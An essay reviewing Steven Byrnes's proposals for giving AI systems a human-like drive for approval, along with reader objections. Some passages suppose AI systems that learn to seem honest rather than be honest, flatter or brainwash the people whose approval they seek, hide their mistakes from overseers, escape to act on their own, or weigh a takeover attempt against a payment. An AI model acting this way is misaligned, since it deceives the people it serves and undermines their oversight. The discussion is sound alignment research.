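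The same drive could explain why someone can crave candy and wish she didn't. The craving comes from one innate reward and the wish mostly from Approval Reward. When she reflects on this conflict, she may change her behavior a great deal. Byrnes expects a machine without Approval Reward to gain little from reflection except better ways to pursue its existing goals. A machine with Approval Reward might change even more than a person, since it may be able to rewrite itself. That would make it more open to correction but also make its future behavior harder to predict.

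People also tend to defer to those they are helping. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, points out that if some creatures hated the way we were trying to help them, most of us would try a different way. A machine with a fixed idea of what is good for the creatures would treat their objections as an obstacle. Byrnes gives a similar explanation for why most people find it abnormal to use others like parts of a car engine.

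Byrnes's account of long-term planning is less convincing. An 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor has never experienced the rewards of being one, so Byrnes thinks something must reward her for taking chemistry now, and that this reward is nearly always pride or approval. He says the same of someone saving for a car. A reader objects that a concept broad enough to explain saving for a car could explain almost anything. Byrnes's own rule about wants also allows for people doing things as a conscious means to a further goal, and saving for a car seems to be a clear case.

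Byrnes estimates that about 99 percent of people take some pride in following norms and are willing to punish those who break them. If police officers, judges and tax officials are like this, they have a good chance of catching the people who aren't. By contrast, in a society of machines that followed rules only when doing so benefited them, every rule would have to work against anyone who could gain by breaking it, including its enforcers. But as Byrnes also notes, a good constitution doesn't quickly transform a corrupt country. Presumably people there care about approval as much as people elsewhere, so the drive for approval can support bribery as well as honesty, depending on the norms.

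Another reader objects that the only minds we know with human-level general intelligence are mostly sociable, so it seems odd to treat ruthlessness as normal and kindness as the thing to explain. Byrnes replies that about 1 percent of people are sociopaths, and that others can switch off their compassion. Jailers, for example, lock doors because they understand that prisoners want to leave. These examples are good evidence that a mind can understand people without caring about them. They are weaker evidence that Approval Reward is what keeps people from being ruthless, since affection and sympathy could also do this.

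### Would a machine learn to value approval anyway?

If people learn to want approval because it is useful, a machine might learn to want it too. A reader of Byrnes's post suggests this with the example of tipping a waiter in a restaurant you will never visit again. You can't predict what will happen later that day, and the waiter might save you from a mugger. Pleasing people could therefore be a sensible policy for any intelligent agent in an uncertain world.

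Byrnes answers with an analogy to his own rule of wearing boots in the snow. As he got older, he learned why the rule was useful, and now he sometimes leaves the boots at home, which works better for him than wearing them every time. Similarly, a machine that had learned that approval is useful would please people by default, but it would stop whenever it could detect that their approval was no longer useful.

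A person almost never becomes so powerful that other people's opinions have no practical effect, but an AI system might.

Designers may therefore have to add the drive on purpose, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how. He makes an exception for language models, which imitate people who have the drive. He takes no position on whether this imitation will last as models become more capable, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI. Other readers think language models will, or that commercial pressure will favor systems that are equally easy to steer. For them, whether the imitation lasts matters more than how to write a new reward function.

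### Seeming honest or being honest

The most obvious objection is that a system with a drive for approval might flatter and deceive people to get it. Byrnes discusses this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, his 2026 post on giving such drives to AI. Suppose designers make a system care about the approval of one person, Hugh. They can't easily choose which of his opinions it learns from. Hugh may often approve of honesty, but in every case the system learns from, he is approving of how it appears to him. Byrnes therefore expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, and to lie when that works better.

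Byrnes prefers a less direct route, which he illustrates with a man called Bob. Bob might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts. Or he might love the taste of wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then feel proud of being like them. Byrnes thinks this second route could turn a system's pleasure in understanding into pride in telling the truth. He is still unsure how this works in people. One possible mechanism is a kind of interference between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, but he doesn't know whether it would persist in a very intelligent system.

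A more powerful system could do more than lie. If it wanted people to admire it, it could brainwash them, or alter their brains so that they felt more admiration than any human can now. Byrnes replies that people also care about the approval of figures whose standards they can't change, such as Jesus or a cartoon hero.

However, a person can choose a different imaginary judge. A reader of *6 reasons* says he deliberately replaced the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional type he had invented. He says he had been extremely selfless but then began to feel proud of acting in his own interest. He also reports that the deaths of people he loved have hardly affected him since. This is one person's account of his own mind, but it describes the failure that designers should worry about. A machine that could edit itself might make such a change much more easily.

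### People whose approval doesn't count

An approval drive also protects only the people whose approval the system values. One reader points out that birds have preferences about food and territory, but we don't seek their approval. An advanced AI system might see humans the same way and care only about the opinions of other AI systems.

Byrnes agrees that human social drives often fail to respond, such as when you aren't paying attention to someone, misread what they feel, or see them as an enemy, as unimportant or as a kind of automaton. He suggests using ordinary machine learning to build detectors for human faces and speech, so that the system's drives respond reliably to people. The detectors could also mistake teddy bears for people and lead the system to spend resources on their welfare. Even good detectors wouldn't keep the system from seeing a person as unimportant, because that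 depends on what it thinks after recognizing them.

One reader says that if everyone's approval counts, the system may adopt whatever the majority believes. The reader sees an advantage in this, because the system's values could change along with society's, and few people today would want a machine with the colonial values of the 1600s. But the reader adds that powerful groups could gain control of such a system, or a majority could approve of something evil. Another reader gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, whose fellow doctors rejected his evidence that washing their hands would save patients, which gave doctors who wanted their colleagues' respect a reason not to wash.

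In his reply, Byrnes lists jockeying for credit, avoiding blame and competing for status among the bad effects of Approval Reward. If several AI systems wanted the same people's approval, each could gain by hiding its mistakes or making the others look worse. Byrnes would like to leave status-seeking out of AI systems, but since he traces it to the same mechanism as pride in following norms, designers can't just remove one and keep the other. They would have to find settings that strengthened pride much more than competition, and he doesn't claim to have found any.

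### Power over the approvers

The desire for approval may restrain people only because they might be caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feels ashamed. He worries that a much more intelligent system could make plans so unlikely to be discovered that it wouldn't imagine being caught. In that case, a drive for approval would lead people of similar power to cooperate but wouldn't protect them from a much more powerful machine.

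He argues against this by looking more closely at his own motives. He fears being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing in public when he is confident he is right. So he thinks he really cares about being an honest person. This is a plausible reading of his feelings, but he has spent his whole life among people who could catch him lying, so it can't show how long his honesty would last if nobody could.

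History doesn't settle the question either. People often behave badly when they have unchecked power, but Byrnes offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample. He thinks Lee stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore, though he concedes that Lee's power wasn't absolute. Byrnes also considers that human kindness may need occasional reminders from real people, and that designers could adjust whatever makes these reminders necessary. But if the reminders keep a person's idea of approval accurate, removing the need for them would create another problem. He concludes that a motive like pride in one's virtues can survive a great imbalance of power, but only in a certain kind of design.

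### Adding sympathy

Approval Reward might work better alongside Sympathy Reward, the proposed drive that makes a friend's happiness rewarding whatever its cause. A system with both would have a reason to care about people who have no opinion of it.

Sympathy would make an AI system care how people feel, but sympathy alone could be disastrous. A powerful system that wanted only to increase pleasure might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Most people would hate this idea, so a system that also cared about their approval would have a reason to respect their wishes and not do it.

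The two drives could still conflict. Byrnes considers a system that wants to maximize pleasure without breaking society's norms. It could shift those norms a little at a time, perhaps without intending to, until people approved of the drip. He replies that a system with foresight should notice where its actions are leading and disapprove of that too. This foresight helps only if the system's pride depends on the long-term effect of its actions as well as on whether each step looks acceptable.

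He also argues that a good balance must exist. Sympathy Reward overwhelms everything else if it is strong enough and does nothing if it is weak enough, so somewhere in between it should affect the system's behavior without taking over. But a system anywhere in that range could still be unsafe, and a balance that worked in training might fail once the system had more power. Byrnes calls his argument a reason to think the problem isn't impossible in principle, and he doesn't know what the right setting would be.

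### A favorite plan that its author expects to fail

After four months of work on these questions, Byrnes prefers modifying the human social drives to copying them into a machine. His favorite plan in *Notes* is a system that wants to understand the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it finds, even when they don't want to hear it. He calls it a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". Its honesty would come mainly from its dislike of confusion, but he would keep some desire for real people's approval, partly because he thinks it also supports respect for democratic fairness.

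He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse. A system that wanted immediate approval would flatter people, and one that wanted their eventual approval would brainwash them. Even a system that took pride in being helpful might avoid telling people they were wrong, because most people don't think it is kind to keep arguing. His judgment also depends on a scenario in which several teams are about to build machines that learn as the human brain does, and people have only months or a few years to prevent a catastrophe. If we had more time, a less ambitious system might be good enough.

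One reader of *Notes* suspects that disagreeable nerds, the model for this plan, unconsciously pursue the arguments that will raise their status. A machine without that motive would need some other way to choose among the many possible arguments. Byrnes would give it long-term goals and a pleasure in figuring things out, as he believes he has himself. He accepts that this has to be balanced carefully, since a system that cared too much about the future would try to escape and fix things on its own.

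Others doubt that safe motives have to be human-like. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that they only have to produce safe behavior in the dangerous situations a system actually meets. A system that firmly refuses to take certain actions might then be safe enough without pride or sympathy. The essay admits that this doesn't fully address the risk that a system will find harmful plans its rules don't forbid.

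A longer disagreement under *Notes* concerns systems that dislike risk. Suppose a system values wealth according to this formula:

value = 1 − e^(−dollars / 100)

Suppose an AI system values outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, and a guaranteed $500 is worth 0.993 to it. If an attempt to take over the world has an 80 percent chance of success and failure would leave the system with nothing, the attempt can't be worth more than 0.8, however rich success would make it. The system should therefore prefer a modest payment to rebellion. The reader who defends this approach thinks it could make almost any goal safe, so designers wouldn't need to give the system a wish for approval.

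Byrnes objects that people would still have to judge the system's work. If they follow only the plans they understand and like, a cautious system has a reason to offer appealing plans instead of good ones. If they follow its plans without checking, its caution no longer protects them, because it can take what it wants without risk. The reader concedes the flaw but thinks that a fully trusted system could defend people so reliably that it would have no reason to rebel. Byrnes replies that a system with that much freedom is already out of human control, and people would have to live with whatever it wanted.
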